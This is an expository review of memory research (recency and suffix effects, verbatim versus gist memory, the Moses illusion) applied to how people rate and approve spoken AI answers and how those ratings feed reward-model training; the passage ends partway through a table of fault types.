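# How listeners' memory limits affect the evaluation of spoken AI answers

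## What a person must remember to judge a spoken answer

Spoken evaluation means judging the quality or correctness of an AI answer by listening to it. The rater may be a paid worker comparing two voice models for a developer, or a customer deciding whether to let an assistant go ahead with a booking. She hears the answer in one order, at the speaker's pace, and each word is gone once spoken, so she has to remember anything she wants to use at the end of a long answer.

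Whether this spoils her judgment is hard to settle, because the relevant research measures several different things. Psychologists have tested memory for lists of words and digits for well over half a century, and other researchers have tested how well people understand passages they hear or read. Ratings of AI answers are much newer, and they record what people liked or approved of. Results about lists can at best hint at how people will rate answers. Someone who can repeat only five words of a list may follow an hour's lecture easily, then give it a low rating because it bored her.

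### Scores, choices and live approval

The simplest way to judge a spoken answer is to give it a score. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had people rate answers on a slider from 1 ("Terrible") to 100 ("Perfect"), with the number hidden so that earlier scores would not anchor later ones. Each person in the audio group heard two answers to the same prompt, one after the other, for 20 prompts. They could not skip ahead on the first playing, but could then replay an answer as often as they liked. The *Step-Audio-EditX Technical Report* (2025) describes a coarser scale, used for a speech-editing model. Raters gave each of 20 responses to a prompt a single mark out of five that covered correctness, prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech) and naturalness.

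More often the rater chooses between two answers. In *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2024), Cho, Jedema and colleagues had raters listen to both answers in full, without text, before choosing. The raters then marked the winner as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. In *WavAlign* (2026), the researchers hid which model had produced which answer, shuffled the order for each rater, and let raters replay the answers.

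Public comparisons are less tightly controlled. In Gosai, Gu and colleagues' *Voice Showdown* (2026), a ranking run by Scale AI, ordinary users vote in the middle of their own conversations. Answer A always plays first, a transcript appears beside the audio, and users may vote after hearing three seconds of each answer, or seven to eight words at 150 words a minute. The test in Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Overview* is closer to real use. Raters hold live calls with two models whose identities are hidden, for instance to book a dental check-up, and say at the end which call they preferred. The demonstration calls last between two and a little over three minutes, so the opening of the first call may be five minutes old when raters vote.

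When a user approves an AI system's proposal during a conversation, the approval triggers an action instead of being recorded as a score. Amazon's *How to Book Local Services with Alexa+* describes an assistant that repeats the details of an appointment and books it once the user agrees. OpenAI's *Realtime 2.0 Prompting Guide* tells developers to set "clear confirmation boundaries before write actions", which are actions that change something, such as a calendar or an account. Confirming an action this way is a small, everyday case of voice-based oversight, in which a person checks, approves or corrects an AI system mainly by listening to what it says.

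These arrangements place very different demands on memory. Single-pass listening, in which the listener hears an answer once with no replay, pause or text, is the hardest case. Live calls come closest to it, although a caller can ask the assistant to repeat itself. A rater who can replay the answer doesn't have to remember as much if she uses that option.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

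A developer who wants to train a model on such judgments usually goes through four steps.

1. The developer gathers prompts and has one or more models produce at least two answers to each.
2. Raters listen and choose, or give scores from which the developer works out a winner. The stored records of which answer people liked better are the preference data.
3. The developer trains a reward model on those records. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out one number, a prediction of how well people would rate that answer.
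4. The developer trains the speaking model to produce answers to which the reward model gives high numbers.

The third step has a simple formula. Write r(x, y) for the reward model's number for answer y to prompt x, y_c for the answer the rater chose and y_r for the one she rejected. In the standard version, which Cho and colleagues follow, training makes this quantity as small as possible over all the pairs:

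loss = −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ converts the difference between the two numbers into the probability that the rater would choose y_c. If the model puts the chosen answer 2 points ahead, that probability is 0.88 and the loss is about 0.13. If it puts the chosen answer 2 points behind, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is about 2.1, so training makes a large adjustment toward reversing the order. Direct preference optimization uses the same records to adjust the speaking model directly, without a separate reward model.

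The formula has no term for the rater's reasons. If she preferred an answer because she had forgotten the sentence that made it wrong, her vote counts exactly as much as a careful expert's. Developers do filter their data. *Step-Audio-EditX* used only pairs whose scores differed by more than 3 points, which on a whole-number scale from 1 to 5 means one sample scored 5 and the other 1. For *UniSRM* (2026), a reward model for speech, three people had to listen to both samples of each pair in full, and the developers kept a pair for the later training stage and for testing only if the majority agreed with a label that the AI model Gemini had already given. Such filters remove close calls and many individual slips, but not a mistake that everyone missed.

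Cho and colleagues collected 20,000 pairs judged by ear, and the dataset behind *SDiaReward* (2026), another speech reward model, holds 11,000 pairs in 200 hours of audio. These datasets are already large, but the second averages only about 65 seconds a pair, so much of what people currently judge by ear is short enough to remember easily.

### Working memory

Baddeley (2012), in *Working Memory*, describes working memory as a system that stores and manipulates a limited amount of information at a time. He divides it into several parts. The phonological loop matters most for speech. It consists of a store for speech sounds and a rehearsal process, in which people repeat the words to themselves, aloud or silently. The store holds sounds for only a few seconds unless rehearsal refreshes them.

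Baddeley and Hitch, in *The phonological loop as a buffer store*, report that people correctly recalled about 90% of sequences of five unrelated words when the words had one syllable, and about 50% when they had five syllables. Long words take longer to say, so people can rehearse fewer of them before forgetting the first ones. The rule of thumb from these experiments is that people can remember about as many words as they can say in two seconds. When the experimenters prevented rehearsal by making people repeatedly say "the", recall dropped and short words were no longer easier to remember. Psychologists still disagree about whether the sounds fade with time or whether other material overwrites them.

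In an experiment that Baddeley recounts, people tried to remember digits they had seen while a voice spoke in a language they did not know. The voice impaired their recall even though they had been told to ignore it. A rater who silently repeats a number from the start of an answer is in a worse position, because the speech that follows is in her own language and she has to pay attention to it.

How much fits into working memory depends on what counts as one item. The traditional figure is seven items, from a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, reviewed a wide range of experiments and concluded that the real limit is three to five chunks, about four on average. A chunk is a group of things strongly associated with one another and weakly associated with everything else in mind. Cowan's example is the string of letters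 fbicbsibmirs. Its twelve letters are too many to remember separately, but someone who notices FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS has only four chunks to remember.

The limit of four appears only when the experimenter prevents people from rehearsing or grouping the items, and Cowan himself lists seven opposing views, including that no such general limit exists. Later work supports him under the same conditions. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes a study by Chen and Cowan in which people who could not rehearse recalled about three chunks, regardless of the list's length or whether each chunk was a single word or a familiar pair.

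People can follow a spoken answer with more than four points in it because they build up an account of what it means as they listen, rather than storing its words. Most of that account sits outside working memory. Baddeley studied a patient, PV, who could repeat back only two spoken digits, yet she conversed fluently and understood what people told her. She failed only on long, artificial sentences that required her to remember the beginning until the end. Healthy students who had to reason while holding up to eight digits in memory took as much as 50% longer, but they made no more errors.

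Some judgments about a spoken AI answer require the listener to still remember its beginning when it ends.

### What a reader can do and a listener cannot

A reader can reread a line, skip a paragraph, slow down at a number, or go back and forth between two sentences. She can also see how long the text is before she starts and spread her attention accordingly. Someone who hears an answer only once can do none of this. Justice, Lomax and colleagues (2018), in *Are working memory and behavioral attention equally important*, tested 370 children in the first three school grades and found that working memory mattered more for understanding passages they heard than for passages they read. The explanation they had proposed beforehand was that readers set their own pace and can reread. The children were six to nine years old and many were still learning to read, so the result is only suggestive about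 adult raters.

People also read faster than they listen. In his review *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019), Brysbaert combined 190 studies of 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. People reading aloud average 183 words a minute, and audiobook narrators speak at 140 to 180.

The slow pace of speech matters because it puts more time between one part of an answer and another. The pace itself does not strain the listener. *A Lingering Question Addressed*, a study of reading and listening rates, reports that comprehension stays good up to about 275 words a minute, so people can easily follow an assistant speaking at 150.

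Suppose someone asks a voice assistant how to take a medicine, and the answer runs to 600 words. She hears "no more than three tablets in 24 hours" near word 60 and "one tablet every six hours" near word 540. One tablet every six hours adds up to four in 24 hours, so a patient who follows the second instruction around the clock exceeds the limit in the first.

| | Listener, 150 words a minute | Silent reader, 240 words a minute |
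|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 4 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Daily limit (word 60) | after 24 seconds | after 15 seconds |
| Six-hour schedule (word 540) | after 3 minutes 36 seconds | after 2 minutes 15 seconds |
| Time between the two | 3.2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Way back to the first claim | memory only | a glance up the page |

A faster voice would not change the picture much. At 183 words a minute the two claims are still 2.6 minutes apart.

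To catch the fault by ear, the listener has to remember the limit of three tablets a day, work out that one tablet every six hours makes four, and notice that the two conflict. A daily maximum and a schedule make only two chunks, which is within even Cowan's limit. But she also has to understand the 480 words in between, and she has no sign at word 60 that she will need the number again, whereas people in a list experiment know that a test is coming. Because exact wording tends to fade before general meaning, she may well remember that there was a daily limit but forget the figure.

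### Three judging tasks

"Was that a good answer?" can mean several things, and the tablet answer comes out differently under each.

A rater may be judging her overall impression of an answer, including whether it was clear, helpful, pleasant to listen to and about the right length. She can form and revise that opinion as she listens, so at the end she needs to remember the opinion but hardly any of the sentences behind it. The tablet answer might do very well on this kind of judgment, and a rater who calls it clear and thorough may be right about how it sounded.

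A rater checks a claim by comparing it with something outside the answer, such as her own knowledge or the leaflet in the packet. If she is a pharmacist and knows the correct daily limit, she can do this at the 24-second mark and then only has to remember her verdict. If she has to look up the limit after the answer ends, she must still remember the exact figure she heard more than three minutes earlier.

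Checking whether the parts of an answer agree takes no medical knowledge. A reader of the tablet answer only needs to divide 24 by six. A listener must also remember the earlier claim when the later one arrives, so of the three tasks, this one depends most on memory. Expertise can hide that dependence. The pharmacist may report an error in the tablet answer because one of the doses is wrong, without noticing that the two conflict. A panel of pharmacists could therefore do well on such answers almost regardless of how much they remembered.

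Each of these tasks takes longer when the rater must choose between two answers. If the tablet answer plays first and another four-minute answer follows, the rater votes more than seven and a half minutes after hearing the daily limit. Live approval usually shortens them, because the listener mostly has to check one or two claims, and a good assistant states those right before the "yes". In the dental example from Artificial Analysis, the caller is instructed to have the day and time read back to her. Even so, the organisers rely on her only for her preference, and use the transcript and action log to check whether the model made the right booking.

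## Why the end of a spoken list is remembered best

When people hear a list of unrelated words and repeat it straight away, they recall the last few words especially well. When they read the list silently, their recall improves much less at the end. This advantage of hearing over silent reading is called the auditory recency advantage. Memory researchers call it the modality effect, which is easily confused with the instructional modality effect, a separate finding about learning from diagrams.

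The advantage for the last items in a spoken list is one of the better-established findings in memory research, but nearly all the evidence comes from lists of words, digits or letters. The same effect may not explain why a rater remembers how a spoken answer ended but not what came in the middle.

### The serial position curve

Psychologists test immediate memory for lists in two main ways. In serial recall, people must repeat the items in their original order, and an item in the wrong place counts as an error. These lists usually have five to eight items. In free recall, people may give the items in any order, and the lists usually have 10 to 40 items.

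In both tasks, the experimenter can plot how often people recalled the item at each position in the list. This plot is called the serial position curve. Beaman and Morton (2000), in *The separate but related origins of the recency effect*, gave 16 students 38 lists of 16 common words for free recall, half through headphones and half on a screen. The curve for heard lists starts fairly high because people remember the first words somewhat better than the middle ones (the primacy effect). It then drops, stays low through the middle and climbs steeply over the last few words. The curve for silently read lists is slightly higher in the early middle and climbs less at the end.

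Hearing the items helps more in serial recall than in free recall, but the advantage covers fewer list positions. Ward and Beaman (2024), in *The Working Memory Model and the relationship between immediate serial recall*, describe serial recall of the final heard item as nearly perfect.

Grenfell-Essam, Ward and Tan (2017), in *Common Modality Effects in Immediate Free Recall and Immediate Serial Recall*, suspected that this contrast came from the length of the lists rather than the task. They gave 40 people lists of 2 to 12 words, at one word a second, without telling them in advance how long each list would be. Half the people did free recall and half did serial recall. Each person heard 35 lists, silently read another 35, and wrote down what they remembered after each one. When the lists were the same length, the two tasks gave much the same result. The table shows the list positions where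 people reliably recalled words better after hearing them or after reading them, counting words as correct in any order.

| Words in the list | Heard better, free recall | Heard better, serial recall | Read better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | none | none |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | none |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | none |
| 6 | 5, 6 | 5, 6 | none |
| 7 | 7 | 6, 7 | none |
| 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 7, 8 | 4 (free recall) |
| 12 | 11, 12 | 10, 11, 12 | 2, 4, 5 (serial recall) |

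In a second experiment, 40 other people read words aloud or silently. Reading aloud improved memory for the end of the list in much the same way, so the advantage does not depend on hearing someone else's voice.

The last column of the table shows the inverse modality effect, in which people recall earlier items better when they read them silently. Researchers hardly noticed this effect for a long time. Grenfell-Essam and colleagues reviewed 44 articles that had found the usual advantage at the end of the list. Eight reported the inverse effect, and another 13 had it in their data but didn't mention it. Fifteen showed no sign of it, and the remaining eight gave too little information to tell.

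The inverse effect, better recall of earlier items when they are read, can cancel the advantage of hearing the items at the end. In *Memory as embodiment* (Macken, Taylor and colleagues, 2016), 22 students heard or read seven letters and then clicked on them in the right order. They did better on the sixth and seventh letters after hearing them and on the fourth after reading it, but there was no reliable difference over the whole list. The auditory recency advantage therefore doesn't mean that people remember speech better than text overall.

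### The suffix effect

One more spoken word can remove much of the advantage. The standard experiment goes like this.

1. A person hears, say, seven digits in one voice at a steady pace, and knows that she will have to recall them in order.
2. Straight after the seventh digit, the same voice says one more word, such as "go". She knows that she does not have to remember it.
3. She recalls the digits. She now makes many more errors at the end of the list, and does little better there than someone who read the digits silently.

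This loss is called the suffix effect. It is odd because the extra word gives her nothing more to remember. The size of the effect doesn't depend on what the word means, how common it is or how emotional it is, but how the word sounds matters a great deal. A written word or a sound other than speech causes little or no loss. Hughes (2024) explains in *The phonological store of working memory* that extra speech in a different voice is also less likely to cause it.

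Earlier work suggested that the extra word impairs recall only if it comes within 2 seconds of the last item. But Watkins and Watkins (1980), in *The modality effect and echoic persistence*, found substantial suffix effects when the word came 2 or 4 seconds after the last item. In another of their experiments, people waited 18 seconds before recalling a list. A visual task just before recall did not reduce the advantage of hearing the list over reading it, while a task involving sound almost eliminated that advantage. Watkins and Watkins concluded that an echo of the last items can persist for many seconds and that people use it directly when they recall the list.

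The delay before an extra word may matter less than whether the word seems to belong to the list. *A framework for interpreting recency effects in immediate serial recall* (Nairne, 1988) describes an experiment by Frankish and Turner in which the digits came at about ten a second. An extra word could then do little damage to recall even when it came less than a second after the last digit. At that speed, a gap of a few tenths of a second is already long compared with the gaps inside the list.

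### A store for unanalysed sound

Crowder and Morton proposed the classic explanation in 1969. They suggested that people have a brief memory, the precategorical acoustic store, that holds speech as sound before they identify it as words. This memory lasts at least a few seconds, but each new sound overwrites the one before. By the end of a list, only the last item or so is left, and the listener can use it to supplement ordinary short-term memory. Readers have no visual trace that lasts as long. The suffix impairs recall of the last item by overwriting it in the store.

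If the benefit of hearing a list comes from remembering its sound, that explains why a suffix, an extra word added after the list, hurts recall when it is spoken but not when it is written. It also fits an experiment in which Crowder used lists of words that sound the same, such as "pear", "pair" and "pare". Hearing these words gave no advantage over reading them, because listeners could not use the sound to tell which word it was.

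Other results are much harder to explain with such a store. People also remember the end of a list better when they lip-read it or silently mouth it as they read, although there is no sound to store. In another experiment, which Nairne recounts, people heard an ambiguous "wa" after a list. How much it impaired their recall depended on whether they believed it was speech or a trumpet. If the store held sound that listeners had not yet identified, their beliefs about the source of the "wa" should have made no difference.

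Glenberg tested the idea of an echo more directly in *A retrieval account of the long-term modality effect*, which reports five experiments with 126 undergraduates. The students tried to remember pairs of words, with a distracting task between pairs. Even after a long interval filled with distraction, when any simple echo should have faded, they recalled the last few pairs better if they had heard them than if they had read them.

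The inverse effect is another problem for the idea of an additional store for sound. Such a store could explain why listeners do better at the end of a list, but not why they do worse in the middle.

### Grouping and rehearsal

Macken and colleagues explain both effects by how people group what they perceive. Listeners tend to hear a list read in a steady voice as a single unit, much as they hear notes as a tune. The edges of the unit are distinct, so the last item stands out, but the items inside it are harder to pick out. Words that appear one at a time on a screen don't group in this way. The end of the list is therefore less distinct for readers, but they can more easily pick up each new word and add it to the string they are silently repeating.

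If this is right, preventing silent repetition should remove the reader's advantage in the middle of the list but not the listener's advantage at the end. Macken and colleagues predicted this result and found it in a test of 24 students, who whispered "8, 9, 10" repeatedly while the letters were presented.

In an experiment by Nicholls and Jones, a spoken "go" after a list of digits removed the advantage of hearing the list. The experimenters then played a separate series of "go"s alongside the digits, so that listeners heard the final "go" as part of that series rather than as the end of the list. The advantage returned, even though the same word came at the same moment after the last digit. If each new sound overwrote the last in memory, the advantage would not have returned.

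Nairne's account combines the two ideas. He treats the memory of each item as a set of features, some from the sound of the voice and some from the inner speech that both listeners and readers use. A new item overwrites similar features of the previous one, but only if the person takes both to be part of the same group. He cites an experiment by Frankish in which pauses split spoken lists into groups. Recall improved most for the last item of each group, as expected if items mostly overwrite others in their own group.

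### Interference from recall itself

Recalling some items makes it harder to recall the rest, an effect called output interference. Grenfell-Essam and colleagues think heard items resist it better than read ones. Their evidence is that when people began recall with the first word of the list, and so reached the last words late, they remembered those last words much better if they had heard the list than if they had read it. This advantage mostly disappeared when they began with one of the last four words.

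Beaman and Morton had found much the same in their students' answer booklets. Students began their recall with the final two words of the list together 27 times after hearing it and 27 times after reading it. They recalled those two words together later in their answers 51 times after hearing a list, but only 10 times after reading one. Students who started elsewhere could often still return to the end of a list they had heard, but seldom to the end of one they had read.

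This is good evidence of where the advantage appears, but weaker evidence of its cause. Grenfell-Essam and colleagues did not control where people began recalling, and trials on which people start from the beginning may differ in other ways from trials on which they start near the end. Cowan's group did control this, by telling people whether to start recalling nine digits from the first, the fourth or the seventh. At first they too found a much larger advantage when people started at the beginning. In a later study they allowed for the fact that people who start near the end score almost perfectly either way, and found about the same advantage wherever people started.

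Two later, large web-based experiments on free recall raise a similar doubt. People were more likely to begin with recent items after hearing a list than after reading one, which Grenfell-Essam and colleagues had not found in their comparison of heard and silently read lists. But hearing still improved memory for recent items whichever item people recalled first. The researchers reproduced both the usual and the inverse effect in a computer model that has no special store for sound. In the model, a person links each item to her state of mind when she encounters it. That state drifts as the list goes on, and she later uses her current state as a cue for recall. The researchers assumed that hearing speeds up the drift, which makes her state at the end a poor cue for the early items, and that it also strengthens the link between each item and her state of mind when she heard it. The model needs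 both assumptions to produce the two effects together.

Listeners reliably remember the end of a spoken list best, but the explanation is still uncertain. The simple store seems the weakest of these accounts because it does not explain the inverse effect or the results with repeated "go"s. Grouping explains those results best, but Macken and colleagues' experiments used short lists of letters that had to be recalled in order, and a good account also has to work for longer lists that people recall in any order. Ward and Beaman still include the suffix effect and the recall of lip-read lists among the findings a complete explanation must cover.

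### Eight safety steps

Suppose someone asks a voice assistant how to replace a ceiling light, and it reads out eight safety steps.

1. Set the ladder on a level floor.
2. Turn off the light at the wall switch.
3. Let the old bulb cool.
4. Turn off the circuit at the breaker box.
5. Tape over the breaker so nobody turns it back on.
6. Test the wires for voltage before you touch them.
7. Photograph the wiring before you disconnect it.
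8. Check the highest wattage the new fitting allows.

The steps take about 25 seconds to say at 150 words a minute. In free recall of eight spoken words, Grenfell-Essam and colleagues' participants started with the first word on 39% of lists and with one of the last four on 49%. If steps are recalled like words in a list, a listener who had to repeat them immediately would probably begin with the ladder or with something near the end. She would probably remember the ladder, the photograph and the wattage, and would be most likely to forget steps 3 to 5. Compared with someone who had read the steps silently, she would do better on the last two or three and perhaps worse on step 4, which protects her from a shock.

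A real listener would probably remember step 4 better than this suggests. Someone who remembers testing the wires for voltage is unlikely to forget that the power should be off, and anyone who has changed a light before already knew about the breaker. Listeners have no such clues when they try to recall random nouns. But each step is a sentence of five to ten words, and eight sentences are much more to remember than eight nouns.

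It is also unclear what would count as the last item. If each new word overwrites the sound of the one before, the advantage might cover only the words "fitting allows", not all of step 8. If listeners group the words by step, the final word of every step might be remembered slightly better. The list experiments cannot settle this question, because their items were single words, letters or digits.

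Now the assistant adds, "Anything else I can help with?" This is very close to a laboratory suffix, because it comes immediately, in the same voice, and contains nothing the listener needs to remember. She would probably lose much of the boost that hearing the list gave to her memory of step 8, and perhaps of step 7. Her memory of the early steps should hardly change, because hearing gave them no such boost.

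Waiting a few seconds before asking the question might not help, given what Watkins and Watkins found at 4 seconds. The question may be worse than an ordinary suffix, since the listener has to think of a reply and say it aloud. Glenberg's results suggest otherwise, because his students kept some advantage through a good deal of distraction. Even if the advantage disappears completely, the listener should still remember step 8 about as well as someone who read it.

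Most of what an assistant says is followed by more speech. In a list of eight steps, five come after step 3, and several minutes of talk may follow a warning in the middle of a long answer. If the auditory recency advantage applies to spoken answers at all, it helps listeners remember whatever the assistant said last, which is often an offer of more help.

### Recalling an item and judging it

A rater may remember step 8 word for word without knowing whether the advice about wattage is right. If the assistant had left out the breaker step, remembering the last two steps well would not help her notice that it was missing.

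Even within memory research, the pattern depends on the task. In *Auditory and visual short-term memory*, people had to detect a change in a sequence of syllables, which is closer to judging than repeating a list is. They did better overall when they saw the syllables, and hearing helped only when the change came at the last position. In *Auditory Short-Term Memory Behaves Like Visual Short-Term Memory*, people only had to recognize earlier items, and an item's position in the sequence had much the same effect whether they had seen or heard it. Neither task involved deciding whether a statement was true or an answer was good.

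The list experiments support a fairly firm prediction that people who hear a list and must repeat it immediately, with nobody speaking in between, will recall the last few items better than people who read the list silently. The experiments give no reason to expect that raters will catch more errors at the end of an answer, score an answer higher for a strong ending, or prefer the second of two answers. A preference for the second answer would be order bias, which can shift a rater's judgment even when she remembers both answers well.

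## How exact wording fades while meaning remains

To repeat a list of unrelated words in a memory experiment, people have to remember the words themselves, but they can forget the exact words of connected speech and still know what the speaker meant. Psychologists call memory for exact wording "verbatim memory" and memory for general meaning "gist memory."

Losing the exact wording is often harmless. Someone who hears "The pharmacist gave the patient a leaflet" and remembers it as "The pharmacist gave a leaflet to the patient" has lost nothing she is likely to need. But sometimes the meaning depends on a word or two. "Do not stop when you feel better" becomes the opposite advice without "not". A rater who remembers only that the answer mentioned two tablets can't tell whether two was the maximum ("Take up to two tablets") or the minimum ("Take at least two tablets").

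### Twenty seconds of further speech

Much of what psychologists believe about how fast wording fades goes back to an experiment Jacqueline Sachs published in 1967. She played 24 recorded passages to 96 people. After each passage, they heard a test sentence and had to say whether it was identical to a sentence in the passage or slightly different. They also classified any change as a change in meaning or form. In one passage, a man sent a letter to Galileo. In the test sentence with a changed meaning, Galileo sent the letter to the man, while a sentence with a changed form described the original event in a different word order.

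Sachs also varied how much more of the passage people heard before the test: nothing, 80 syllables or 160. At 150 words a minute, 80 syllables take about 20 seconds. When tested immediately, people were good at noticing every kind of change. After 80 or 160 syllables, they were still good at noticing changes of meaning but did little better than chance on changes of form. Sachs concluded that listeners keep the form of a sentence only for the short time they need to understand it, and then store the meaning.

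Sachs's results, which concern memory for passages, are partly reassuring for spoken evaluation. Swapping the sender and recipient of a letter changes the wording only slightly, yet listeners were still good at catching such changes some 40 seconds later. Swapping "up to" for "at least" also changes the meaning, so these results give no reason to expect listeners to forget which was meant. But listeners may never take in the meaning that precisely in the first place, and later experiments suggest that this happens often.

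### What happens at the end of a sentence

In 1971 Robert Jarvella asked when listeners lose the wording. He interrupted people as they listened to connected speech and had them write down, word for word, as much as they could of what they had just heard. The same clause, at the same distance from the interruption, belonged either to the sentence people had just heard or to the one before it. This invented pair works the same way:

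- The electrician stayed late. Because the test had failed, she called the office.
- The electrician stayed late because the test had failed. She called the office.

Jarvella's listeners recalled the final clause best in both versions. They recalled the middle clause ("because the test had failed") much more accurately when it was part of the final sentence than when it was part of the previous one. The words and the delay were the same, so time can't explain the difference. People seem to lose a sentence's exact wording once they have finished processing it.

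Other experiments complicate this account. In *Immediate memory for words from main and subordinate clauses*, adults and young children heard two-clause sentences and then had to recognise a word from one of the clauses. When neither clause depended on the other, nearly all groups were faster with words from the second clause, as Jarvella's results would suggest. When one clause was subordinate (beginning with "because", for example), they were usually faster with words from that clause, even if it came first. *Discourse Context* found that listeners treated a clause with a pronoun as its subject as a complete unit only if an earlier sentence had made clear who the pronoun referred to. Listeners therefore don't lose the exact wording at every clause boundary, but they can't be relied on to remember it for anything much older than the sentence they are hearing.

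### Traces of wording that last

Some psychologists think the classic experiments made verbatim memory look worse than it is. In *A test of verbatim memory*, Wagers contrasts the work of Sachs and Jarvella with that of Bates, Masling and Kintsch, which suggested that people preserve exact wording in more natural settings. In *Incidental verbatim memory for language*, Gurevich and Johnson (2010) presented 300-word texts to people once, without warning them of a test. People recognised and recalled whole sentences more often than expected by chance, even when the experimenters controlled for memory of the gist. Six days later, people describing scenes reproduced sentences they had heard, without being asked to recall anything.

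Kuhbandner (2020), in *Long-Lasting Verbatim Memory for the Words of Books After a Single Reading*, measured how much exact wording readers remember. He had 41 students read 32 pages of a popular science book, supposedly to judge how well it taught its subject. He then showed them two versions of each page that differed in one unimportant word, such as "current" in place of "present", and asked which version they had read. After correcting for lucky guesses, he estimated that they remembered 20.9% of the words immediately after reading and 7.3% a week later. The 20.9% estimate means they chose the right version about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

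This kind of memory would rarely help raters, who hear only one version of an answer and have no alternative to compare it with. Kuhbandner's students saw both versions side by side with the critical word underlined, and most of the time they still felt they were guessing. Even when they said in the immediate test that they knew which page they had read, they were wrong 22% of the time.

Gist can also be more or less detailed. In *Sentence Memory*, Kintsch, Welsch and colleagues (1990) distinguish memory for a text's words, the ideas its sentences express, and the situation it describes. In the reading experiments they modelled, the words faded fastest and the situation lasted longest. A listener who remembers the idea that the limit is three tablets a day can check a later sentence against it even if she has forgotten the wording, but she can't do this if she remembers only the situation,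 a patient taking tablets sensibly through the day.

Listeners may remember only the gist more often than readers do. Hildyard and Olson (1982), in *On the comprehension and memory of oral vs. written discourse*, concluded that people who hear a story attend mainly to its theme and to what the speaker meant, while readers recall more incidental details and judge more accurately what the text stated. *Comprehension of Writing and Spontaneous Speech* reports a similar difference among undergraduates, who answered questions about literal content more precisely after reading than after listening, even when readers got no more time than listeners. But the listeners heard spontaneous speech and the readers got formal prose, so some of the difference may come from the style of the passages. An AI answer read aloud is usually closer in style to the formal prose.

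### Similar items compete

A listener can also have the right fact in memory and retrieve the wrong one. Sekerina, Campanelli and Van Dyke (2016), in *Using the Visual World Paradigm to Study Retrieval Interference*, give the example of a sentence that opens with a girl, then describes the little boy walking with her, and only then reaches the verb "smelled". The listener now has to recall who did the smelling. The girl and the boy both fit, and this competition, called retrieval interference, makes the listener slower and more likely to get it wrong.

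Van Dyke and McElree had shown earlier that competitors can come from outside the sentence. Their participants memorised three words, such as "key", "pen" and "earring", and then read a sentence about a button that a maid had either spotted or sewed. People can spot any of these things, but only a button makes sense with "sewed". Readers spent 578 milliseconds on "spotted" and 540 on "sewed". Without the words to memorise, the difference disappeared.

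Sekerina and colleagues repeated the experiment with speech. They showed 24 students four pictures, including the button, and then played the sentence while tracking the students' eyes. During the verb, about 27% of looks went to the button when the verb fitted all four objects, and 29% when it fitted only the button. During the words just after the verb, the figures were 26% and 31%. So listeners seem to experience interference from similar items.

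The evidence that interference makes listeners misunderstand is weaker. The choice of verb did not reliably affect how well students answered a yes-or-no question about the sentence, and they got only 32.9% right overall. Sekerina and colleagues suggest that the speech was too fast for people who were also memorising pictures, but difficulty alone should push scores towards 50%, not far below it. The researchers also discovered afterwards that they had recorded the two sets of sentences in different sessions, with slight differences in rhythm. They argue that this worked against the effect they found when the pictures stayed on the screen, but it spoiled a second version of the test in which the screen went blank.

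All this happened within single sentences. A whole spoken answer contains far more details that a listener could confuse, though also more clues to tell them apart. Suppose an assistant compares three home insurance policies, each with a price, an excess (the part of a claim that the customer pays) and a limit on claims. If it ends by recommending "the one with the £250 excess", the listener has to pick out that figure from nine and remember which insurer it went with.

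### Errors that fit the theme

Even a listener with a perfect memory can miss an error that sounds right. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although they know it was Noah. Erickson and Mattson first reported this "Moses illusion" in 1981. Participants knew some questions might be faulty, yet they answered about 52% of the faulty ones as if nothing were wrong. The wrong name has to fit the story, however, since nobody was misled when the question named Nixon instead.

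People make such mistakes with speech too. Baker and Wagner read statements aloud and asked people whether each was true. People judged about 89% correctly when the false detail was in the main clause, but 81% when it was in a subordinate clause. Listeners also repair sentences without noticing. *Multiple Solutions to the Same Problem*, a study of how older adults with impaired hearing understand sentences, gives the example "The mother gave the candle the daughter." People tend to hear the missing "to" because they expect speech to make sense. This usually helps when noise hides a word, but it could also make a faulty answer sound correct.

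Reading helps but doesn't solve the problem. In *Listening Speaks to Our Intuition While Reading Promotes Analytic Thought*, Geipel and Keysar found across five experiments with 1,243 people that participants relied more on intuition when they heard information than when they read it. The experiments' tasks included spotting distorted sentences of the Moses type and judging whether arguments were valid, according to *To Write or Not to Write*, a paper on creative problem-solving.

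Readers still miss many errors. In *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) gave 98 students 40 written questions, half of them faulty, and told them to choose "can't say" if a question had no answer. The students gave the Moses-type answer to 49% of the faulty questions. They chose "can't say" for only 39% of the faulty questions and for 11% of the sound ones. Some students didn't know the facts, since other students from the same university got only about 70% of them right when asked directly. But in later experiments, paying people for correct answers reduced the illusion only slightly, so carelessness is not the main cause.

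How closely people attend to a word depends partly on emphasis. In *Shallow processing and attention capture in written and spoken discourse*, Sanford, Sanford and colleagues (2006) presented short texts twice, sometimes changing one word the second time. Readers noticed more changes when the word was in italics, and listeners did when the speaker stressed it. *Linguistic focus and good-enough representations* describes a similar experiment with readers, who took in the full meaning of a word more often when the passage made it the focus. A listener may therefore miss the difference between "up to" and "at least" even a second later, if nothing in the sentence draws attention to it.

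### Which faults depend on which memory

The table groups some possible faults in a spoken answer about medicine by what a rater must remember to notice them after the answer ends. The grouping is an inference from experiments on sentences and passages, none of which used AI answers.

| Fault | Example | What the rater must remember |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong topic | The user asked about tablets and the answer covers a skin cream | Gist |
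| Implausible conclusion | The answer recommends a week's tablets at once to make up for missed doses | Gist |
| Wrong quantity | "Four tablets" instead of "three tablets" | The figure and what it counted |
| Wrong scope | "All adults" instead of "most adults" | The word "all" |
| Wrong negation | "Do take it with food" instead of "do not take it with food" | Whether the sentence contained "not" |
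| Wrong attribution | The answer credits the manufacturer with advice from an online forum | Who gave the advice |
| Missing condition | "Halve the dose" instead of "halve the dose if you are over 65" | Whether an "if" limited the advice |

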